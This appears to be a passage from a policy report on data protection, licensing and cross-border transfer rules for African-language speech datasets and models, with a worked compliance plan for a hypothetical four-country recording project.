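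The synthetic voice is the easier case because the company never had a valid legal ground and the model's weights reproduce her voice. The company should take the service down and delete the model. The EDPB says European authorities may order a developer to erase part or all of an unlawful dataset, or the model itself, after weighing whether a lesser measure such as retraining would be enough.

| Response | Cost | Reliability | Does the law require it? |
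|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the recordings and leave them out of future training | Low | Does not change existing models | Yes, with exceptions |
| Delete the model | Loss of the product | Complete, for copies the developer controls | Yes for the copied voice; rarely for a recogniser |
| Retrain without the recordings | A full training run, sometimes several | High, if the starting model never used them | An authority may order it; no clear automatic duty |
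| Machine unlearning | Usually less than retraining | Uncertain | No |

Retraining is the most reliable way to remove one person's data from a model while keeping it working. The computing required depends on how the developer built the model. *WaxalNet*'s best single-language models each took 5,000 training steps on two powerful processors. The longest-trained model for all 19 languages took 20,000 steps, and removing one Luganda speaker from it would mean retraining it for the other 18 languages too. Pooling languages may reduce memorisation but increase the computing needed for a later withdrawal.

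The C-elo Labs models would be harder to retrain because each stage of training started from the previous stage's model, so a clip used early influences every later version. To remove that influence, the company would have to go back to a model trained before the clip was used and repeat the later stages without it. Developers who expect withdrawals should keep a clean starting model and a record of which recordings each version used.

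Another method divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers, so a withdrawal requires retraining only one model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) reports that this made removal 4.6 times faster than full retraining on a simple set of shopping records, but only about 1.4 times faster on a complex image task. Speech recognition is more like the image task, and a small language dataset may not have enough recordings to divide.

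Machine unlearning more often means adjusting a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the chosen data. Compressing the model can undo much of this. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues found that language models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget after unlearning, and 83% once the models were compressed by storing each weight with less precision. This is a serious problem for African languages, because developers often compress models to run on cheap devices.

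Unlearning methods usually need the person's recordings, so a developer who plans to use one has to run it before deleting the audio. The EDPB mentions unlearning as a possible safeguard but does not treat it as equivalent to erasure. Under this safeguard, people could report that a model reproduces their data, and the developer could repeat their test and then try to remove the data from the model.

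It would be sensible for the university to delete the speaker's recordings now, leave them out of the recogniser's next training run, and test whether the current model reveals anything about her. If it does, the university should withdraw the model until it has been retrained. The consent form should explain this to speakers before they record.

### African rules written with AI in mind

Few African countries have separate AI laws, so most of the rules that apply to training are in data protection acts or proposed changes to them.

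| Rule | Status | Effect on the synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria's directive, arts. 42–44 | In force since September 2025 | Impact assessment, testing and monitoring |
| Angola's draft law, arts. 33 and 36–38 | Proposal | Ban on AI that compromises privacy; callers must know that they are hearing AI |
| Ghana's Data Protection Bill, 2025 | Not law | The speaker would own her personal data |
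| Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill | Introduced in the Senate in February 2026 | None unless it becomes law |

Article 43 of Nigeria's directive requires a controller that uses AI on personal data to assess the effects, including those on vulnerable people, and to file its technical and organisational limits with the regulator. The controller should first try the system in a low-risk setting, correct any harmful results and test again. If it cannot reduce the privacy risk, it may have to abandon the system. The Lagos company could have found the problem with the bank's voice at this stage by playing samples to people who knew the speaker.

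Article 42 comes close to benefit sharing. It states that personal data belongs to the person it describes, and that a business that earns money from it should give people ample opportunity to benefit, through corporate social responsibility or similar measures. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission may audit companies against this standard. But the article calls sharing "ethical" and sets no amount, so a speaker could hardly use it to claim a royalty. A company could probably comply by funding a Hausa literacy programme, even if the speaker takes no part in it.

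Angola's draft would give people a right to clear information about an AI system, an explanation of its decisions and human involvement in them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. These rights mostly help people the system makes decisions about, such as loan applicants, and do much less for those whose recordings trained it. The draft's ban on systems that compromise privacy is more useful to speakers, since an unauthorised copy of someone's voice could fall under it. Its scraping offence could also apply when a developer collects training data.

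The Future of Privacy Forum expects the ownership rule in Ghana's Bill to affect AI development and the reuse of data. If the company had recorded the woman in Kumasi, it would be harder to decide whether she also owned part of the model. Her ownership of her personal data should extend to a synthetic voice that reproduces hers, but a recogniser trained on recordings of 250 speakers can't sensibly have 250 owners, each with a veto.

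The separate members' bill on medical data also covers the national health database, according to The New Statesman's *Ghanaian MPs propose bill to restrict medical data transfers* (2026). If it passed, a developer who trained a model on recorded consultations might need parliamentary approval to send the weights abroad, unless nobody could identify patients from them.

More AI laws may follow. TechCabal reports that Senator Karen Nyamu introduced Kenya's AI Bill on 19 February 2026 and that South Africa is discussing legislation. Nigeria's National Assembly has published a digital economy bill with a chapter on AI that begins with principles for AI development. Mauritius wants an EU adequacy decision to support its outsourcing industry, which gives it a reason to stay close to European practice.

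### What would the EU's reform change?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package to simplify digital rules. One change would state explicitly that developers may rely on legitimate interests to train and run AI, unless another law requires consent. Developers would still have to balance those interests against people's rights, and people could object without giving a reason.

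For most speech projects, this would clarify the law more than it would permit anything new, because Opinion 28/2024 already accepts that legitimate interests can justify training. It would not be enough to justify the bank's voice, because the company would still have to explain why it needed that particular woman's voice, and she could object as soon as she found out.

Another change would help with sensitive remarks accidentally left in a training set. A developer would have to try to avoid collecting them and remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, it could keep the model but would have to stop the information from appearing in the output. A Dutch university that found a few mentions of diabetes in thousands of hours of Dholuo speech might therefore not have to retrain its model.

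The Commission also proposed that information should count as personal data only for an organisation that can reasonably identify the person. This would strengthen the position of a partner who receives weights without the recordings or the key to the speaker codes.

These changes have no effect until the European Parliament and the Council adopt them and they start to apply. A European partner should follow the existing GDPR and Opinion 28/2024 unless it can cite an adopted text.

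### Do licence terms pass to the model?

A developer who fine-tunes an existing model has to follow both that model's licence and the training data's licence. *WaxalNet* released most of its models under CC BY, but those built on MMS, Meta's multilingual speech model, keep its CC BY-NC licence. The fine-tuned weights are a modified version of Meta's weights, so the team could not remove the ban on commercial use.

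The restriction makes little difference to commercial users in this case. The fine-tuned MMS models had an average word error rate of 36.2%. Another group of *WaxalNet* models, built on Omnilingual ASR, reached 35.0% at a similar running cost and may be used commercially. MMS did better for Amharic and Tigrinya, so the restriction matters more to companies working in those languages.

It is less certain whether the licence on the recordings passes to the model. Share-alike terms apply to adaptations, and a model that has learned general patterns of Luganda doesn't obviously adapt anyone's recording. A model that can reproduce training material is closer to an adaptation. The WAXAL dataset page lists CC BY-SA for most of the languages in *WaxalNet*. If share-alike did pass to the weights, the CC BY models for those languages would carry the wrong licence, and the MMS models would have no valid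 licence, since CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC cannot be combined.

The narrower reading is that share-alike covers published changes to the recordings and transcripts but not ordinary trained weights. This reading fits the licence better and avoids that result. Until a court decides, a developer who wants certainty can ask the dataset's owner for written permission. Dataset makers who want their terms to cover models should say so in the licence, after getting contributors' agreement.

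A model built on several earlier models has more terms to check. The C-elo Labs speech recognisers started from an NVIDIA model. Another developer adapted it to Kenyan Swahili, and Gatere then trained the adapted version on the African Next Voices recordings. A buyer would have to read the terms for both earlier models and for the recordings.

*WaxalNet*'s usage guidelines also prohibit surveillance and cloning a voice without consent. Like Swivuriso's statement against cloning, these guidelines may not bind users of a model under CC BY. The speaker in Kano has a stronger claim under data protection law, because that claim doesn't depend on the company having accepted a licence.

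## How could a four-country speech project comply?

The hypothetical project records Dholuo in Kenya, Hausa in Nigeria, Kinyarwanda in Rwanda and isiZulu in South Africa. Suppose it now recruits 500 adults per country instead of 250, yielding about 2,000 hours of speech. A university in Nairobi still coordinates partners in Lagos, Kigali and Johannesburg, plans to use a foreign cloud host, and has promised its funder a public release. The plan below is an illustration, not legal advice.

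The team should first change the app to upload to a server in the speaker's country instead of the foreign cloud. The local partner can then check the recordings, cut revealing remarks and continue recording while it waits for permission to export.

### How many transfers does the project need?

If each of the four partners sends its recordings to the other three, there are 4 × 3 = 12 cross-border transfers. If three partners send theirs only to the fourth, in Nairobi, there are 3. Storing the data in the cloud and sending the pooled corpus back to the partners add more.

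| Type of flow | All partners share with each other | Three partners send to Nairobi |
|---|---|---|
| Between partners | 12 | 3 |
| To a foreign cloud | 4, if each partner stores its copy there | 1 |
| Return of the pooled corpus | 0 | 3 |
| Total before public release | 16 | 7 |

Sending everything through Nairobi avoids fewer permissions than these totals suggest. Once Nairobi returns the pooled corpus, each country's recordings have reached the other three, which again makes 12 combinations of origin and destination. Hausa recordings that reach Kigali through Nairobi, for example, still need a legal basis for going to Kigali. Routing through Nairobi avoids many more permissions if the partners receive only the trained speech recogniser.

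Pooling the recordings in Nairobi also brings those from the other countries under Kenya's export rules. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner exempts data passing through Kenya only if nobody there accesses or uses it. Staff in Nairobi would listen to the files and correct the transcripts, so uploading the files to the cloud would count as exporting all 2,000 speakers' data from Kenya.

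The transfer map for the Nairobi design looks like this:

| Sender | Recipient | Data | Purpose | Transfer route | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagos | Nairobi | Coded Hausa audio, transcripts and labels | Pooling and training | Contract | No general requirement; confirm with the regulator |
| Kigali | Nairobi | The same for Kinyarwanda | Pooling and training | Consent and Rwanda's model clauses | Transfer authorisation and storage certificate |
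| Johannesburg | Nairobi | The same for isiZulu | Pooling and training | Binding agreement | Prior authorisation, unless the agreement is enough |
| Nairobi | Foreign cloud host | Pooled corpus | Storage and computing | Consent and a contract with safeguards | Proof of safeguards for Kenya's regulator; partners' written permission |
| Nairobi | Lagos, Kigali and Johannesburg | Pooled corpus | Training | Consent and the partners' agreement | Written permission from each partner whose data is included |
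| Nairobi | Approved users | Release version | Research and product development | Consent and a data use agreement | As for the cloud host, for each user |

The map leaves out names, phone numbers and payment records because each partner pays its own speakers and keeps those records in its own country. The partners should match files by speaker codes created for the project, not by ID or phone number. In South Africa, the Information Regulator's *Guidance Note on Application for Prior Authorisation* (2024) requires authorisation when an organisation uses such an identifier for a new purpose in order to link its data with another organisation's.

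### What would each regulator need?

The Johannesburg partner may not need prior authorisation for the transfer itself. The Information Regulator lists binding agreements among the things senders should assess, which supports the argument that a strong contract is enough. The partner should record its reasoning and apply for authorisation if it has doubts about the contract. The application form includes questions about whether staff have had data protection training in the past two years and whether the organisation has had a recent security breach, so the partner should train its staff before applying.

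The Lagos partner has no official transfer contract to copy. Mondaq's *Cross Border Data Transfers* reports that the Nigerian regulator had not yet issued a transfer instrument, and that a schedule to its 2025 directive sets the adequacy test instead. One criterion is whether people can enforce their rights in the receiving country. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Commission's General Application and Implementation Directive* lists approved instruments among the permitted routes, so the partner should ask whether its own contract needs approval.

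Rwanda is the hardest case. Article 48 of *Rwanda's law on the protection of personal data and privacy* lists authorisation, consent and necessity as conditions for a transfer, but doesn't state whether one of them is enough. They are probably alternatives, because few transfers could meet all three. However, King'ori and allAfrica's *Why 2026 Is the Year of Accountability for Data Controllers and Processors* both treat prior authorisation as required. The Kigali partner needs a certificate to store data abroad in any case, so it should apply for the authorisation and the certificate together.

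According to PwC's *Data protection in Rwanda*, the storage certificate lists the exact platforms an organisation may use. The partners would therefore need to choose the Nairobi server, the cloud host and the site for the public release before applying. If they later changed cloud company, they would have to go back to the regulator.

Rwanda's ratification of the Malabo Convention may help with transfers from Kenya to Rwanda. But Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner decides case by case, so the Nairobi partner should have a contract with all three other partners.

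### Central, national or federated?

The partners can pool the recordings, keep four separate national corpora, or keep each country's audio in that country and train a shared model across the four sites.

| Design | Legal gain | Technical cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central corpus | One access process and one place to manage withdrawals | Low: one storage system and one team | The strictest approval delays everything; one leak could expose 2,000 speakers |
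| National corpora with shared standards | Partners can build the corpora without exporting audio | Moderate: four hosts and regular checks that files match | Release abroad is still a transfer; one partner may run out of money |
| Local storage with federated training | Audio stays in each country | High: processors and engineers at four sites | Model updates may reveal training data; the project produces no open dataset |

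A central corpus is the easiest to check for mistakes, because one person can compare transcripts across countries and notice, for example, that transcribers in Lagos mark pauses differently from those in Kigali. But if all the recordings were in the same system, a court order like the one in the Worldcoin case could remove the data for all four languages at once.

National corpora avoid that problem. African Next Voices already works similarly, since its Kenyan and South African teams published separate datasets. The four partners would agree on file formats, age bands, transcription rules and consent questions. They would also keep all of a speaker's clips in either the training set or the test set, as Wanzare and colleagues did. A shared web page could link to the four repositories. If the Hausa corpus were ready six months before the others, the Lagos partner could release it without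 waiting.

Federated training sends the model to the data. Nairobi would send a starting model to the four sites. Each site would train it on local recordings for a fixed number of steps and return only the changed weights. Nairobi would average the four sets and send the result out for another round. With 500 hours at each site, every country would count equally:

new weights = ¼ × (Kenya + Nigeria + Rwanda + South Africa)

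The method doesn't necessarily reduce internet traffic. At a common audio quality for speech recognition (16,000 samples a second, two bytes each), 500 hours of audio takes up about 58 gigabytes. A model with 300 million weights, at four bytes each, takes up 1.2 gigabytes, and the model travels to the site and back in each round. After 24 rounds, a site would have exchanged about as much data as if it had sent all its audio once.

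It also makes mistakes harder to find. If the Kigali transcripts contain errors, the Nairobi team sees only that the model performs badly in Kinyarwanda, and must ask someone in Kigali to look for the cause. The four languages may also require conflicting changes to the shared weights, so the partners might need a separate layer of the model for each language.

How much federated training helps legally depends on what the updates reveal. As with a finished model, sending an update abroad may be a transfer of personal data if attackers are reasonably likely to recover training data from it. An update based on 500 speakers reveals less about one person than an update from a single phone. The partners could also use secure aggregation, which lets Nairobi see only the combined result. With four sites, though, three partners working together could subtract their own updates from the combined result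 and obtain the fourth. Adding random noise gives stronger protection but usually makes the model less accurate.

The extra work of federated training is hard to justify for this project. *WaxalNet*'s shared model was slightly less accurate than its single-language models. The training schedules differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result gives the partners little reason to expect a large benefit from training four languages together. Each country could train its own recogniser on its own corpus. Federated training makes more sense when several countries hold recordings of the same language, such as Hausa in Nigeria and Niger, and none has enough alone.

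National corpora are therefore the best starting point. The partners can pool selected recordings later if the speakers agreed to it and the partners get the approvals.

### Before recruitment

The team should begin by mapping the data, including the text that speakers will read. It needs permission to use the newspaper sentences before anyone records them, because otherwise it may pay for audio it cannot publish. Van Gassen proposes a licence check before annotation starts, but a speech project should do this before recording. The *Masakhane Playbook* (2026), a community guide to building African language datasets, includes a template for documenting who owns a dataset and what rights third parties have in its sources. It recommends completing the template at project setup and again at release.

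Next, the partners should assign roles. The Nairobi team and the three national partners would choose the prompts and purposes together, so they are probably joint controllers, while the cloud host is a processor. One person at each partner should be responsible for contributors' requests, so that a speaker in Kano doesn't have to contact the Nairobi team.

The next step is to obtain permits, register and complete impact assessments. AfriVoices-KE's two approvals are a good model for the Kenyan part. For Rwanda, DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Rwanda* lists research authorised by the relevant institution among the grounds for processing personal data, and article 52 of the Rwandan law also lets authorised researchers keep data for longer. The Masakhane playbook includes ethical review in its release checklist, which is useful as a final check, but the review itself has to happen before recruitment.

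The team should then write the consent options. It needs draft release terms and a withdrawal plan by this point, because speakers have to know what they are agreeing to. The playbook schedules its licensing agreement for "before dataset publication", which is too late to inform consent. Its consent template has separate parts for data use, storage and contributors' rights, and includes adaptations for spoken consent. The playbook also warns against relying on machine translation for consent forms.

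A real project shows how to divide the explanation. CLEAR Global's *7.3 Informed consent* describes TWB Voice, a recording platform run by a non-profit that works on language access. Users accept general terms when they register, then a separate form about how the project will use their voice. The four-country project could build on this by asking separate yes-or-no questions about:

- sharing with the named partners abroad
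- release to approved users
- commercial use
- synthetic voices
- a voice-matching test before release

Someone who answers no to all five could still contribute to the national corpus, with the same pay.

### Before files leave a country

The partners should sign one agreement with an annex for each country. Kenya's transfer guidance is detailed enough to serve as a first draft. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner expects an agreement to name the recipient countries, set out security measures and breach reporting, require the recipient to return or delete the data at the end, and state who compensates speakers if something goes wrong.

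It also expects the recipient to give the sender unlimited access to check its data protection systems. A university in Kigali might agree to that, but a large cloud company probably won't let a customer inspect its data centres. The team should ask the company what independent audit reports it offers, and ask the regulator whether those would be enough.

The strictest conditions concern onward transfers. The recipient needs the sender's written authorisation for the specific third party, place, data and purpose. It must assess data protection in that place, have the third party accept the same contract, and remain liable for what that party does. It may not pass data on for its own purposes, such as improving a product. A Lagos company in the consortium could therefore train the agreed speech recogniser on Dholuo recordings, but it couldn't send them to a sister company that makes voice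 assistants.

Kenya also requires a record of each transfer with the date and time, recipient, reason and a description of the data. An app that uploaded every clip abroad would create thousands of entries. Sending monthly batches from Nairobi would create only 48 a year, 12 for each of the four outgoing flows to the cloud and the partners.

The partners should apply for transfer approval as soon as they have a final agreement and a named host. While they wait, they can continue recording and transcribing within each country, as long as they have the local permits.

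### Before release

The team next tests whether outsiders could identify the speakers. It can start by counting how many people share each combination of published labels. Five age bands, two genders and four dialects make 40 combinations, with an average of about 12 speakers in each. Adding three education levels makes 120 combinations, with an average of about four. Some combinations would contain only one person, so the team should merge categories or drop a label.

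TWB Voice publishes more detail than would be safe for this project. CLEAR Global's *7.4 Downloading data for publishing* lists year of birth, gender, education level, country and language variant among the labels released with each clip. Fifty birth years, two genders and three education levels give 300 possible combinations, so 500 speakers would average fewer than two per combination. If only one 61-year-old woman in the dataset has a degree, anyone who knows she took part can find her much more easily, even without her name. Publishing an age band instead of a birth year would be enough for most speech research.

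The team should also test whether software can identify speakers by voice. It could ask 50 consenting speakers for a second recording and measure how often software matches each one to the right person among the 500 published voices. Random guessing would succeed once in 500 attempts. None of the four laws sets a numerical pass mark, so the partners should decide before the test what result would make them restrict access. Because the test creates biometric data, it needs its own consent question, and the team should delete the voice templates afterwards. Reviewers also need to check transcripts for mentions of villages, employers and illnesses, which a voice test won't find.

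Storing names separately does not replace these tests, because the recordings still contain the speaker's voice. CLEAR Global's *7.1 Data storage* overstates the protection when it claims that keeping personal details apart from recordings removes any risk of identification. The organisation handles its recordings for synthetic speech better. It uses them internally to train models and publishes only part of them, within its speech recognition dataset.

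The release terms should depend on the test results and the transfer agreements. If each foreign user counts as a transfer recipient, Kenya's onward-transfer conditions rule out CC BY for the audio, so the team needs an exception from the funder and a data use agreement that bans redistribution. The team could still release the text openly if the newspapers agree and the sentences contain no personal data.

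CLEAR Global's controls may have the same gap as AfriVoices-KE's. It approves users and tracks downloads, but its CC BY-NC license lets users redistribute the data non-commercially unless the separate access terms prevent it.

Its handling of withdrawals is worth copying. When a deletion affects a shared dataset, the organisation tells people who have downloaded it, and contributors can ask for information about downloads. In the four-country project, the local partner would receive the request, find the speaker's code and notify the team in Nairobi. Since Kenya allows 14 days to respond to an erasure request, the agreement could give recipients seven days to confirm deletion. Before release, the team should test this process by adding a staff member's recording to every copy and then trying to remove it.

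These steps would add transfer approval, an identifiability test and a withdrawal plan to the Masakhane playbook's release checklist. The checklist has none of these, although the playbook's ethics chapter recommends assessing re-identification risk. The checklist's final item, "Public access ensured", should become "Approved access ensured" for recordings the partners don't publish openly.

### Which step would delay release most?

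Rwandan permission to store and transfer the audio is the step most likely to delay a joint release. Articles 48 to 50 set no deadline for a decision, and the partners can't apply properly until they have chosen every platform. The waits in Kenya and South Africa are easier to plan for because their lengths are known. In Kenya, the 60 days for the impact assessment come before recording starts. South Africa's process takes four weeks, or up to 17 if the regulator investigates.

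If the Rwandan regulator refuses, the project can still go ahead, but Nairobi would receive data from two countries instead of three, and the shared release would have 1,500 speakers. The Kinyarwanda audio would stay on a server in Rwanda. Researchers outside Rwanda couldn't log in to it, because article 49 also covers giving them access to the data. They could send a model to Kigali, where local staff would test it and return the scores. The project could also export a Kinyarwanda recogniser trained in Kigali if documented tests showed that it was unlikely to reveal personal data.

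The South African application would then be the longest fixed wait for the shared release, if the Johannesburg partner needed to apply. A refusal in Rwanda wouldn't delay the other languages if the project kept national corpora, but with one central corpus the team would have to redesign its storage and rewrite its agreements halfway through the grant.

Keeping the Kinyarwanda recordings in Rwanda would also set developers back less than losing one of the other languages might. Wanzare and colleagues note that Mozilla's Common Voice already has over 1,183 validated hours of Kinyarwanda, more than twice what the project would collect. Those recordings are of people reading aloud, so developers would still miss the project's picture descriptions, especially for systems that need to understand ordinary conversation.
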